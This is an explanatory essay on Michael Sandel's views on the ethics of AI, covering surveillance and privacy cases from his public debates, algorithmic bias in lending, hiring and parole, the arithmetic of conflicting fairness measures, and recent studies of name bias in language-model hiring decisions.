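# Michael Sandel on the ethics of AI: privacy, bias and human judgment

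## Who Michael Sandel is and what he has said about AI

Michael Sandel is an American political philosopher who has taught at Harvard University since 1980. His subjects are justice, democracy, markets and merit, and over the past decade or so he has often spoken about the ethics of new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2020 he told the Harvard Gazette, the university's own news outlet, that AI raises three main ethical concerns: privacy and surveillance, bias and discrimination, and the role of human judgment, which he called the hardest of the three.

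Sandel's comments on AI are scattered across interviews, courses and public debates. Many are brief, and many are questions to an audience. The political philosophy behind them is older and far better documented.

### "Justice", neutrality and two ideas of freedom

Sandel first taught his course "Justice" in 1980. In Berfrois' *12 Questions with Michael Sandel* he described it as moving back and forth between philosophical texts and current legal and political disputes. Harvard Magazine's *Justice* (2009) reported that about 14,000 students had taken the course by the year it became a television series, a book and a website. Tens of millions of people have watched it since, according to Harvard University's *Bio*.

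In much of his writing, Sandel attacks what he calls the liberalism of neutrality, the idea that the state should take no side on what makes a life good. A neutral state gives citizens equal rights, lets each choose a way of life, and asks them to set aside their moral and religious convictions when they argue about law. In an interview with Nathan Gardels, *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State* (2026), Sandel granted the appeal of this idea, since people disagree about sexual morality, virtue and how to raise children, and it can seem safer to keep such quarrels out of politics.

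Sandel objects that this neutrality is often a pretence. His example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion. The court said it would stay neutral on the moral status of the fetus, then laid down different rules for each trimester of pregnancy, which looked to Sandel like a moral position. He also thinks that if citizens keep moral argument out of public debate, religious fundamentalism or hyper-nationalism will sooner or later take its place. He would rather have people argue about the moral questions openly, and he cites same-sex marriage as a case where this worked. On his account, it became law in the United States because people changed their minds about the worth of same-sex unions, often after talking with friends and relatives.

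The sociologist Daniel Bell, an old friend of Sandel's, held that no society can survive if it turns non-negotiable moral issues into political ones. Sandel answers that nobody can tell which issues are non-negotiable before trying to persuade the other side. That is a good reason to try, but it helps less where people have tried and failed. In Sandel and Acemoglu's *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market*, an interview published by Project Syndicate in March 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu objected that communities with strong shared values can be harsh to members who do not fit in, and he saw no satisfying answer to this in Sandel's work. Sandel agreed that there is "no easy resolution". His remedy is to build communities that stay open to argument about what their traditions require.

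In the same dispute, Sandel contrasts two ideas of freedom. On the consumerist idea, people are free when they can choose whatever best matches their wants. On the civic idea, they are free only if they have "a meaningful say in shaping the forces that govern our collective life". Someone who gets everything they want from a service whose rules they had no part in making is free as a consumer but, if the service shapes enough of their common life with others, unfree as a citizen. Sandel does not deny that the consumerist idea is appealing. He thinks it has crowded out the civic one while politicians have handed more and more decisions to technocrats, experts who use technical methods to settle questions that depend on contested values.

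### The three concerns of October 2020

The list of three concerns (privacy, bias and human judgment) comes from *Great promise but potential for peril*, a long Harvard Gazette news feature on AI in business and government. The feature draws on several Harvard experts, including Joseph Fuller and Karen Mills of the business school and the economist Jason Furman. It includes only a handful of quotations from Sandel, and the list is the reporter's paraphrase. The ranking, however, is in Sandel's own words. Debates about privacy safeguards and biased algorithms "are by now familiar", he said, "but we've not yet wrapped our minds around the hardest question".

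Sandel's first concern, privacy and surveillance, is about what companies and governments can learn about people from data and what they do with it. He barely elaborated on it in the feature. His second, bias and discrimination, is about algorithmic decision-making, which means using a computer model's score or ranking to decide, or help decide, what happens to a person. His examples were parole, jobs and housing. Third, he asked whether smart machines can "outthink us" or whether some of life's most important decisions require human judgment. He didn't strictly define human judgment, but the ordinary sense fits his usage well enough, in which a person weighs reasons and the particulars of a case and decides.

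He also did not explain why the third is the hardest. His wording suggests a reason, though this is a reconstruction. He spoke of "safeguards" for privacy and of how to "overcome" bias, so he seems to treat both as problems that have remedies. Even if a parole board's software leaked no data and treated every group fairly, people could still ask whether software should decide who leaves prison.

### How a model turns past records into a score

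All three concerns arise with systems that learn from old cases, and Mills gave the Gazette an example. Banks find it slow and costly to judge whether a small business will repay a loan. Software can compare the firm's bank account, taxes and bookkeeping with data from thousands of similar businesses and give the bank an assessment in minutes.

In a simple version, the lender starts with training data, the past records from which a model learns patterns. Each record shows what the lender knew about a borrower at the time, such as income, years in business and number of overdrafts, and whether the borrower later repaid. A program starts with a rough formula that gives each of these features a weight. It applies the formula to the past cases, compares the estimates with the known outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times, until further adjustment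 brings little improvement, and the resulting formula is the model.

In an invented example of the last step, 4 in 100 past borrowers without overdrafts defaulted, compared with 20 in 100 of those with frequent overdrafts. A new applicant with frequent overdrafts would start with a risk score of about 20 per cent, which other features would raise or lower. The application would probably fail if the bank refuses everyone above 15 per cent, but if a loan officer receives the score as one piece of advice, the officer may still approve it.

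No programmer had to write a rule against overdrafts, because the pattern came from the records. A pattern of past unfairness can come from them too, a danger that Mills herself acknowledged. But a person has to choose the 15 per cent cut-off, which does not follow from the records because it depends on how the bank weighs bad debts against good customers turned away.

### Why his questions are not his answers

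Sandel teaches by the Socratic method, which TIME (2025) described as posing a series of questions that help listeners examine their own beliefs. "I only offer my own views toward the end of the semester," he told The Harvard Crimson in *15 Q's with Bass Professor of Government Michael J. Sandel* (2007), adding that by then students are well equipped to disagree with him. A public debate lasts an evening, so the audience may never reach the point where he shares his views.

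An event at Harvard's Sanders Theatre in January 2024 illustrates the technique. The Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024) reports that Sandel showed a clip about the film that used AI to make the actor Harrison Ford look forty years younger. A student, Craig McFarland, objected that this reinforces youth as the standard of beauty. Sandel asked whether it would be all right to use AI to make a young actor look old. His question was meant to separate two easily confused objections, not to defend the film. One objection is to altering an actor's age by computer, and the other is to the worship of youth.

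In another clip, the actor Michael B. Jordan disliked the idea of using AI to bring back the late Sidney Poitier, because Poitier had not chosen it. Sandel asked whether Poitier's consent would make it acceptable, and Jordan was still uneasy. Sandel said there must then be a reason beyond consent and asked what it was. Jordan eventually said that a feeling of authenticity would be missing. Sandel's questions showed that Jordan's objection was not only about consent, but the answer about authenticity was Jordan's, and the exchange does not establish that Sandel considers digital actors inauthentic.

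In 2015 and again in 2024, Sandel asked audiences whether a dating app could choose a partner better than a parent could, so he evidently thinks the question is worth arguing about. To know which answer he favours, we need a passage where he speaks for himself.

### The record from 2015 to 2026

Sandel came to the ethics of AI through bioethics. He served on the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, and wrote *The Case against Perfection*, a book on genetic engineering. For about a decade before 2019, he also taught a course on and off with Douglas Melton, co-director of the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, originally called "Ethics and Biotechnology".

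Sandel still discussed the two subjects together in October 2015, when he led a debate at Faneuil Hall in Boston before a sold-out crowd that voted with red and blue cards. The panel included the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, the media executive Arianna Huffington and two MIT researchers, Andrew McAfee and Sherry Turkle. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Man vs. machine*, Sandel asked whether gene editing should go beyond curing disease, whether apps such as Uber owe their users privacy, and whether insurers may use fitness tracker data to set prices. He warned that a drive for mastery can displace wonder. He also said that science and technology cannot "tell us how they should be used", and that this is our responsibility "as human beings and as democratic citizens".

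By the autumn of 2019 the course with Melton had become "Tech Ethics", which covered AI, robots, algorithms and big data as well as genetics. Sandel told Ryo Takahashi, in *A Brave New World*, that more than 1,000 students packed the hall at Harvard Business School on the first day. Earlier versions had been for undergraduates, but this one was open to the whole university. He attributed the interest to students using the products of technology companies "every hour of every day", whereas designer babies had been somewhat distant from their experience. He again addressed people as democratic citizens, saying they will be at the mercy of new technologies if they do not think through the ethics.

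In July 2020 he led an online debate for the Chautauqua Institution on contact tracing, policing and parole, and The Chautauquan Daily covered it. In the Gazette feature on the three concerns that October, he called for more regulation of large technology companies.

His list had changed by January 2024. At Harvard's Sanders Theatre he named four worries about AI that he considered familiar: lost jobs, amplified human bias, the loss of privacy and the decay of democracy. He then added a fifth, asking whether technology will change what it means to be human. Digital Watch's *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2024) lists the same first four in its summary of a half-hour session he had given at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 17 January, but the summary is machine-generated and its wording is no guide to his own.

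Privacy and bias are on both the 2020 and 2024 lists. The 2024 list adds jobs and democracy and no longer names human judgment. Its fifth question seems to replace that topic but is broader. In 2020 Sandel asked whether machines can take over certain decisions, and in 2024 he asked what happens to people who live among such machines. He still raised the older concern when he closed the Sanders Theatre evening by asking whether the audience would trust a dating app or their mother more to find them a life partner.

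Since then he has talked more about work and self-government. According to the producers' summary of the Center for Humane Technology's June 2025 podcast *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?*, he argued that abundance produced by AI could deepen inequality and leave society hollow. In the interview with Acemoglu he said directly, "We are not effectively steering AI in a democratic direction." He applied the civic idea of freedom to AI, arguing that people choose the direction of innovation and that citizens should deliberate about it instead of leaving the choice to venture capitalists. He deferred to Acemoglu on the economics, saying he had learned much of what he knows about AI and the future of work from him. The shift may be partly due to Acemoglu, an economist who studies automation, asking about that subject, but Sandel had put jobs and democracy on his own list two years earlier.

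The latest version of "Tech Ethics" is a two-and-a-half-hour online course with Jordan as guest. Enrolment was open by 26 February 2026, when Harvard Online sent the email *Join actor Michael B. Jordan and Harvard Professor Michael Sandel* (2026). Harvard Online's *Tech Ethics* describes the course as teaching techniques for articulating one's values and weighing competing considerations. It does not mention any conclusion about AI that Sandel will defend.

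Sandel does not appear to have written a book mainly about AI. His university biography lists seven books, and *The Case against Perfection* comes closest to the subject. The most recent book that Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Professor Michael Sandel Wins Philosophy's Berggruen Prize* adds is *Equality* (2025), written with the economist Thomas Piketty. Neither source lists his journal articles, so he could have written a paper on AI.

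## Privacy, surveillance and the power of technology companies

Sandel has asked far more questions about privacy than he has made claims about it, so we have to infer his view of what makes surveillance wrong from the cases he puts to audiences and his remarks about the companies that hold the data. The cases suggest different answers, and three common accounts of why surveillance is wrong help to interpret them.

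### What makes surveillance wrong

On the simplest account, a company or government wrongs people when it collects or uses information about them without their consent, and free and informed consent removes the wrong. Much privacy law relies on this idea, as do "I accept" buttons. But few people read what they accept, and a person who consents often gives away facts about someone else.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a different test, which she calls contextual integrity. In *Privacy in Context* (2010) she argues that people share information within a setting, such as a clinic or a friendship, and that each setting has norms about how information should travel. To judge a flow of information, she asks who it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Sending a blood test result from a doctor to a specialist respects the norms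 of medicine, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks them. Nissenbaum accepts new flows that break old norms if they better serve the purposes of the setting and wider moral values.

On a third account, the harm is to civic life. People who expect to be watched may stay away from a meeting for an unpopular cause, and whoever holds everyone's records gains power that citizens struggle to check. Both can happen even if each person agreed to share their data.

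Sandel's older work suggests that he would not consider consent enough. His law review article *Moral Argument and Liberal Toleration* (1989) traces a change in what American judges meant by privacy. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives partly because enforcing it could send police into married couples' bedrooms, and the court praised marriage as worth protecting. By 1972 it was describing privacy as an individual's freedom to choose whether to have a child. Sandel objected that the later reasoning set aside the value of what privacy protects. He was writing about sex and family law, but his point also applies to data. If privacy matters because it protects something valuable, a person's agreement to give it up does not show that the exchange was a good one.

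### The Chautauqua debate

On 24 July 2020, Sandel questioned 18 members of the Chautauqua community over Zoom. According to The Chautauquan Daily, he began by asking whether they would support using mobile phone data to track COVID-19 cases, and they split evenly. A physician in favour said that everything in medicine carries risk and that this risk served the greater good. The opponents did not trust whoever would hold the data and expected it to be leaked and used for other purposes.

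Sandel then asked the supporters about using the same data to enforce stay-at-home orders on people who had tested positive. The newspaper does not report how many agreed. One supporter would accept it during the emergency but thought it would be a problem in the long term. An opponent feared that the authorities would go on to use phone data against people who missed a child-support payment.

The data and the disease are the same in both questions, but in the second the data can be used against the person it came from. Someone who accepted tracing purely for the greater good has no obvious reason to reject enforcement, since it might prevent more infections. Anyone who accepts tracing but rejects enforcement must care about something besides the size of the benefit. Contextual integrity may describe that concern well, because information shared to warn other people has become evidence for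 a penalty. The consent account also explains the objection if people signed up only for tracing, but not if the app's terms mentioned enforcement from the start.

The worry about child support turned out to be reasonable. Singapore's government had told the public that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then passed a law limiting such use to serious crimes.

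Sandel's third question was about predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it, but he asked only about forecasting where. Typically, software divides a city into small squares and scores each one from the times and places of past crimes, and police patrol the squares with the highest scores. Sandel told the group to assume that crime falls in places that use such measures. Eight people supported this kind of predictive policing and ten did not.

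His assumption rules out the easiest objection, that the software does not work, so opponents need another. The newspaper quoted the objection that historical crime data is biased against minority communities. This still applies under his assumption, because crime can fall across a city while some neighbourhoods bear an unfair share of the policing. One supporter wanted to look at police departments already using the technology and at how their communities had responded, which is sensible but in effect declines the hypothetical. The vote itself shows little, since it differs from the even split on tracing by one person.

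In practice, the seminar's assumption that predictive policing works is generous. In a field trial with the Los Angeles police, George Mohler and colleagues reported in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015) that patrols guided by their model cut crime by an average of 7.4 per cent. Several of the researchers had ties to PredPol, the company that sold the software. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu later examined 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, for the news site The Markup (2023). Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Patrols could have deterred some of the predicted crimes, but a Plainfield officer told the reporters that the department had hardly used the software.

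### Insurance, taxis and the price of refusing

In 2015, Sandel asked whether Uber owes its users privacy and whether insurers may use Fitbit data to price health cover. The Harvard Gazette reported the questions but no answer from him. He returned to both questions in Tokyo in May 2019, with eight panellists at an event run by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. Fujitsu's *How can we rebuild trust in the digital world?* reports the discussion at length.

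Sandel described a wearable device that reports sleep, diet and drinking to a health insurer in return for a large discount. Six panellists said they would wear it and two said they would not. Fujitsu's accounts conflict on how the audience voted. The English account says 70 to 80 per cent were willing to share their data, while Fujitsu Journal's *AIをどこまで信頼するか？* (2019) says about the same proportion refused.

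The panellists' reasons are more useful than their votes. Ian Bradbury, a Fujitsu executive, would share his health data if the insurer used it only for the intended purpose, a condition close to contextual integrity. The designer Yasuhiro Sasaki would share even his genetic data, but not his private conversations, because he did not want to involve his family and friends. Yuko Yasuda, of the United Nations Development Programme, felt watched and feared that discounts for healthy people would lead to insurers refusing to cover people with a genetic abnormality.

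Sandel then changed the example from health to driving, with a device that records speed, braking and night trips for a car insurer. The panel split four to four. Edmund Cheong, who worked for Malaysia's social security organisation, had been happy to share his health data but refused to share his driving data. He explained that he often drove long distances at night and expected his premium to go up, and that he did not consider driving more intimate than health.

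Cheong's answer exposes a weakness in relying on consent. Suppose an insurer covers four equal groups whose care costs £700, £900, £1,100 and £1,300 per person, and charges everyone the average of £1,000. If the healthiest group shares its data for a lower price, the average cost of the other three rises to £1,100. The £900 group now gains by sharing too, which raises the average for the rest to £1,200, and then the £1,100 group follows. The last group pays £1,300 whether it shares or not, because refusing has become a sign of poor health. The law professor Scott Peppet described this process in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Although nobody in the example is forced to share, nobody can keep their health private at the old price. Sandel's 2015 question covered both raising and lowering prices, while the 2019 version offered only a discount, but the example shows that a discount for some can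 raise the price for others.

Sandel gave the panel an example of what Uber's location data can reveal. The company had found that many men visited a certain area late at night, which raised a suspicion of prostitution. Contextual integrity fits this case well too, because a passenger gives an address to get a ride, not to provide evidence about his sex life.

Summing up, Sandel said that people seem bothered when data is "deeply connected to who we are", though they disagree about which data that is. He presented this as a principle emerging from the panel, but it is shaky. It does not cover Cheong's worry about his premium. It also suggests that data is either personal or impersonal from the start, when a list of taxi journeys can look impersonal until someone studies where they end.

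### Copies of the dead

Sandel also asked the Tokyo audience to imagine software that gathers a person's emails, tweets and online comments to build a "digital twin" that family and friends can talk to after the person dies. About a third of the audience would want to talk to the twin of a loved one, but only two of the panellists would. Mika Takahashi, of Fujitsu, objected that living people keep changing. Sandel replied that the twin could keep learning too, and she answered that it still would not be the person who died. Her colleague Yumiko Kajiwara thought people have to accept death before they can move forward, although she saw some appeal in consulting a company's late founder.

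In Fujitsu's account, nobody asks whether the dead person consented, or whether the friends who had written to that person did. Consent did come up in the 2024 exchange about Sidney Poitier that the Harvard Gazette reported, but Michael B. Jordan was still uneasy. His unease does little to support any theory of privacy, though, because his concern was the lack of authenticity, and a film can be inauthentic without revealing anything about anyone.

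Together, the examples give most support to contextual integrity, although Sandel does not use the term in any of these discussions. The civic account comes up when he talks about the companies, but hardly at all in these examples.

### Who should control the companies

In a 2020 Harvard Gazette feature, Michael Sandel said that business leaders "can't have it both ways", refusing responsibility for the harm AI does while fighting government oversight. He thought big technology companies neither regulated themselves nor faced adequate regulation, and he wanted more of both. Citing Facebook, he called it a mistake to assume that market forces would solve the problem. He also wanted universities to teach every student enough about technology and its ethics to act well as an executive or a citizen. He said citizens should decide what the rules are and what role they want large technology companies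 to play in their lives.

Other experts in the feature were less confident in regulation, though they were not replying to Sandel. Joseph Fuller, of Harvard Business School, said that regulators lack expertise in AI and that even well-informed legislators cannot keep pace with it. He argued that screening every new AI product for social harm before release would be impractical and would greatly slow innovation. He also said that every sizeable business already worries about what is legally and ethically acceptable. Jason Furman agreed that regulators need much better technical knowledge but thought they could do the job. He would give the work to existing agencies, so that the people who oversee car safety would also oversee AI in cars. One risk, noted in the feature, is that an agency may grow too close to the industry it regulates.

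Fuller's point about screening is strong, but Sandel had not proposed screening every product. The weakness of Sandel's position in 2020 was that it included very few detailed proposals. Furman's plan is compatible with that position and supplies some of the missing detail.

Sandel has since become more specific and more worried about power. The day before Donald Trump's second inauguration, he told the New Statesman (2025) that it was hard to be optimistic with Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg in seats of honour. He urged the left to offer a radical critique of "unaccountable, concentrated economic power". When he and Acemoglu spoke in March 2026, Sandel said technology firms hold immense political power and are shaping how people communicate and get information.

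Sandel made his clearest statement about data in April 2026, when he told Gardels that social media companies keep people on their screens to gather personal data and sell them things through targeted advertisements, and that the resulting stream of outrage corrupts public debate. He suggested banning targeted online advertising, so that companies would have to find other income such as subscriptions. He also praised Australia for barring under-16s from social media and joked that he might raise the age to about 75. On this civic account, even users who willingly agree to every term take part in a public debate that the business model has made worse.

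Sandel favours giving citizens a say through assemblies of people chosen by lottery, and he suggested that a whole chamber of the legislature could be chosen that way. He had made a related argument in Harvard Magazine's *Making Waves with Philosophy*, that officials who claimed to be "following the science" in the pandemic were avoiding responsibility for political judgments. Phone tracing illustrates this, because an epidemiologist can estimate how many infections it would prevent, but not how much privacy that is worth.

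But an assembly can vote for surveillance. If two of the ten opponents at Chautauqua had changed their minds, predictive policing would have won, and a say in the decision is little comfort to people in the neighbourhoods being watched. Sandel accepts that individual rights are indispensable. He told Acemoglu that citizens need free speech to challenge the government and majority opinion. A right to privacy could have the same basis, since people also need to meet and read unobserved to dissent. A right with that basis would protect a protester's location better than a driver's braking record.

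### What the law now covers

European law has moved some way towards Sandel's position. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to state why they collect personal data and restricts later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. The Digital Services Act bans advertising that targets children by profiling them, but this is much narrower than the general ban he suggested.

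The EU's AI Act adds prohibitions, which took effect in February 2025. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It does not generally ban forecasts of where crime will happen, so the system Sandel described at Chautauqua could still be legal in Europe. Because these bans apply to particular uses, they avoid the universal screening that Fuller feared. The Act does require checks on a wider class of "high-risk" systems, including ones that price health insurance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed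 delaying these checks.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but it has rules on particular subjects. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers selling health cover to individuals may vary prices by age, location, family size and tobacco use, but not by fitness data. Employers, however, may reward staff who join wellness programmes. California now requires film-makers to get consent from the estate before using a digital replica of a dead performer, which addresses Jordan's first objection but not his second.

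A Texas case shows how far such rules can fall short. Flock Safety sells police forces cameras that read number plates, and many forces let other forces search their records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. That October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging the woman.

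Drivers had not agreed to any of this, and towns that installed the cameras to find stolen cars had not intended to track abortions. Illinois, where some of the cameras stood, had already outlawed sharing plate data for abortion investigations, but the search went through anyway. Flock tightened its controls after the press coverage. The AI Act's limits on facial recognition would not have helped, because they do not cover number plates. Local politics had some effect. Austin let its contract with Flock lapse that summer after residents objected, and trustees in Oak Park, Illinois, voted to cancel theirs. Sandel hopes for this kind of citizen control, though in this case it came after the damage had been done.

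The Texas case also exposes a gap in Sandel's remedy. When he talks about control, he mostly treats government as a check on companies, but in all his Chautauqua questions the government is the one using the data. In 2026 the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits the company had put on the use of its models, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk discussed fears of domestic political surveillance as part of that dispute. The government was resisting restrictions that the company wanted. More regulation by that government would make little sense as a remedy unless citizens or courts could first restrain it.

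## Bias in algorithmic decisions on jobs, loans and parole

A parole board or an employer can obtain data lawfully, with everyone's consent, and still use it unfairly. In an October 2020 Harvard Gazette feature, Sandel said that algorithmic decision-making appeals to people because it seems to offer an objective way past human prejudice. At Chautauqua that July, he had made a similar point while discussing judges whose rulings change around lunchtime, saying "The algorithm doesn't eat lunch," according to The Chautauquan Daily.

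Sandel said that many of the algorithms that help decide who gets parole, a job opportunity or housing "replicate and embed" biases that society already has. He added that AI gives those biases "a kind of scientific credibility" because its predictions seem objective.

The remark about credibility is Sandel's distinctive claim. By 2020 many people had said that biased data makes for biased software, and Sandel called that debate familiar. If he is right, a biased score can do more harm than an equally biased person, because people are less likely to question it. An applicant who thinks a recruiter disliked her accent knows what to complain about, but if a computer gives her 41 out of 100, she may suppose that the number measures something about her. In the feature, Sandel cited no evidence for his claim.

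Karen Mills discussed lending, which Sandel did not mention there. She compared lending software to blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen, and thought it could remove the fear of unfair treatment. But she also thought the chances were "pretty high" that models would repeat the banks' past treatment of African Americans, and she warned of a return to redlining, the old American practice of refusing mortgages in mostly Black neighbourhoods. She expected banks to take care, since the law holds them liable for discrimination and they make money by finding good borrowers.

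### How past unfairness gets into a score

A lending model can pick up past unfairness from its records just as it picks up the pattern about overdrafts. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* that this can happen even if the algorithm treats every group alike.

A model's bias depends heavily on the outcome it learns to predict, which programmers call the label. If the label is "the company hired this person", the model learns to imitate the company's recruiters, including any preference they had for men. Amazon began developing a recruiting tool for software engineers in 2014 and abandoned it in 2017 because it discriminated against women. According to *Invisible Filters* (2025), a study of cultural bias in hiring software, the tool learned from records of mostly male hires and marked down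 résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club".

A label such as "repaid the loan" is better because it records what the borrower did. But a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If its managers used to turn away Black applicants who would have repaid, a model trained on those records can't learn that the managers were wrong. Arrest records have a related flaw, because police find more crime where they patrol more.

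Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other features act as proxies for it. Dwork's example was the postcode. Designers often remove it for this reason, but race gets back in through surnames combined with census data. Age can also act as a proxy in criminal justice. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that risk scores for defendants usually leave out race but include age, and that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. They also describe how leaving out sex can do harm. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate the risk a woman poses. Mills's screen would therefore protect some people and hurt others.

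### When two kinds of fairness conflict

A risk score can work equally well for two groups by one measure and still treat them unequally by another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 prisoners each are up for parole. If released, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would reoffend. The score flags some people in each group as dangerous. In both groups, it flags 80 per cent of those who would reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would reoffend.

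| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would not reoffend. A prisoner in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar prisoner in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

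The arithmetic forces this result. Let *p* be a group's reoffending rate, *c* the share of reoffenders that the score catches, and *v* the share of flags that are right. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − *v*) / *v*

With *c* and *v* both at 80 per cent, the last two terms multiply to 0.2 for each group. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rate must be 20 per cent for group A and 5 per cent for group B. A designer can make the rates equal only by giving up something else. Lowering group A's rate to 5 per cent would mean wrongly flagging only 25 people. If 80 per cent of flags are still to be right, the score could then rightly flag only 100 people, missing 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20 per cent while catching as many reoffenders as before would mean flagging 160 harmless people, and half the flags in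 that group would be wrong. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the score never flags anyone wrongly, but real scores do make mistakes.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, by comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants who had no new charges, 44.9 per cent of Black people had been rated as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both could be right, and researchers soon proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can fully meet both standards. Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the academic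 argument over whether unequal error rates matter hardly affected public opinion, because it seemed obvious that they did.

All of this assumes that the recorded reoffending rates are accurate, but courts usually have only rearrests to go on. Suppose that 200 people in each group would commit a serious offence, and that heavier policing of group A leads to the arrest of another 300 people there for minor conduct that officers never see in group B. The recorded rates are still 50 and 20 per cent. The score still flags 500 people in group A, and the police still rearrest 400 of them. But if the score catches serious and minor offenders equally well, only 160 of the 500 would commit a serious offence. The other 340 are wrongly flagged, out of 800 people in group A who would not commit one. That is a false positive rate of 42.5 per cent, against 5 per cent in group B. Anyone checking the score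 against arrest records would find a rate of 20 per cent in group A and would attribute the gap between the groups to their different reoffending rates. Yet the groups are equally dangerous, so a score trained on serious offending could in principle treat them equally by every one of these measures.

Sandel's phrase about replicating bias covers both versions of the example, but they call for different remedies. If the arrest records are misleading, better data would help. If the rates really differ, perhaps because of old injustices in schooling or work, somebody has to decide whether it is worse to jail harmless people from one group more often or to release more people who will reoffend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls choosing what to predict and how to measure accuracy "normative exercises", meaning that they depend on values. A company that picks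 one measure and calls its product fair has therefore settled a moral question without saying so. Sandel does not discuss fairness measures in his published remarks on AI, but this point fits his general complaint about technocracy.

### Are people any better?

Joseph Fuller told the Gazette that panic about AI bringing bias into everyday life was overstated. He said business has always been full of human biases that cost people jobs and contracts, and that carefully calibrated résumé-screening software lets an employer consider more applicants and should reduce favouritism. The feature prints Sandel's line about scientific credibility as his reply, but it does not quite answer Fuller's comparison of bias in software and people, because it concerns how readily people believe the software.

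There is now good evidence on Fuller's question for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 of these models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except that one name suggested a Black candidate and the other a white one, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human employers at 108 large American firms.

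Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues think that the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour after its initial learning stage first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. They consider a preference in either direction unfair.

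Sandel's 2020 claim that AI replicates human bias therefore does not describe these newer models well. However, the trend rests on a single model from 2023, and the test varied only names, while a real résumé contains many other proxies. Results also depend on the method. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace uses of language models, cites an earlier audit of résumé screening by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, in which models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of cases.

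Language models can also have biases that human recruiters don't. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that they favour résumés they wrote themselves over ones written by people. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. This complicates Fuller's argument, because software that considers everyone can still favour people who know which chatbot to use. It also falls outside Sandel's account, in which the bias comes from society.

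The evidence on lending is less encouraging than the name tests. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, used data on American mortgages to compare older statistical models of default with machine learning. According to a summary by Gao and colleagues, machine learning predicted more accurately but increased the disparities between racial groups. In a hypothetical example, an old model assigns a 10 per cent risk of default to every borrower in some category, while a better one separates them into borrowers with a 5 per cent risk and borrowers with a 15 per cent risk. If 60 per cent of the white borrowers but only 40 per cent of the Black borrowers are in the safer group, the average estimate falls to 9 per cent for white borrowers and rises to 11 per cent for Black borrowers. The gap in interest rates then grows even though nobody has made a mistake about race.

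Human loan officers have a poor record too. Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid over $450 million a year more in mortgage interest than others who posed the same risk. Fuller's point only barely holds here, because online lenders had gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on one major type of mortgage and smaller gaps on another.

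Defenders of algorithms also argue that bias is easier to find in software. Gao and colleagues could show a model thousands of applications that were identical except for the names, which nobody could do to a recruiter without being noticed. The field experiment on human employers took about 83,000 fictitious applications, and it could reveal a pattern at a firm but not why any one manager rejected an applicant. Narayanan agrees that bias is relatively easy to measure in a centralised automated system, and he thinks this is one reason campaigners took up the issue. Amazon's case also supports the argument, since the company found the fault in its tool and dropped it.

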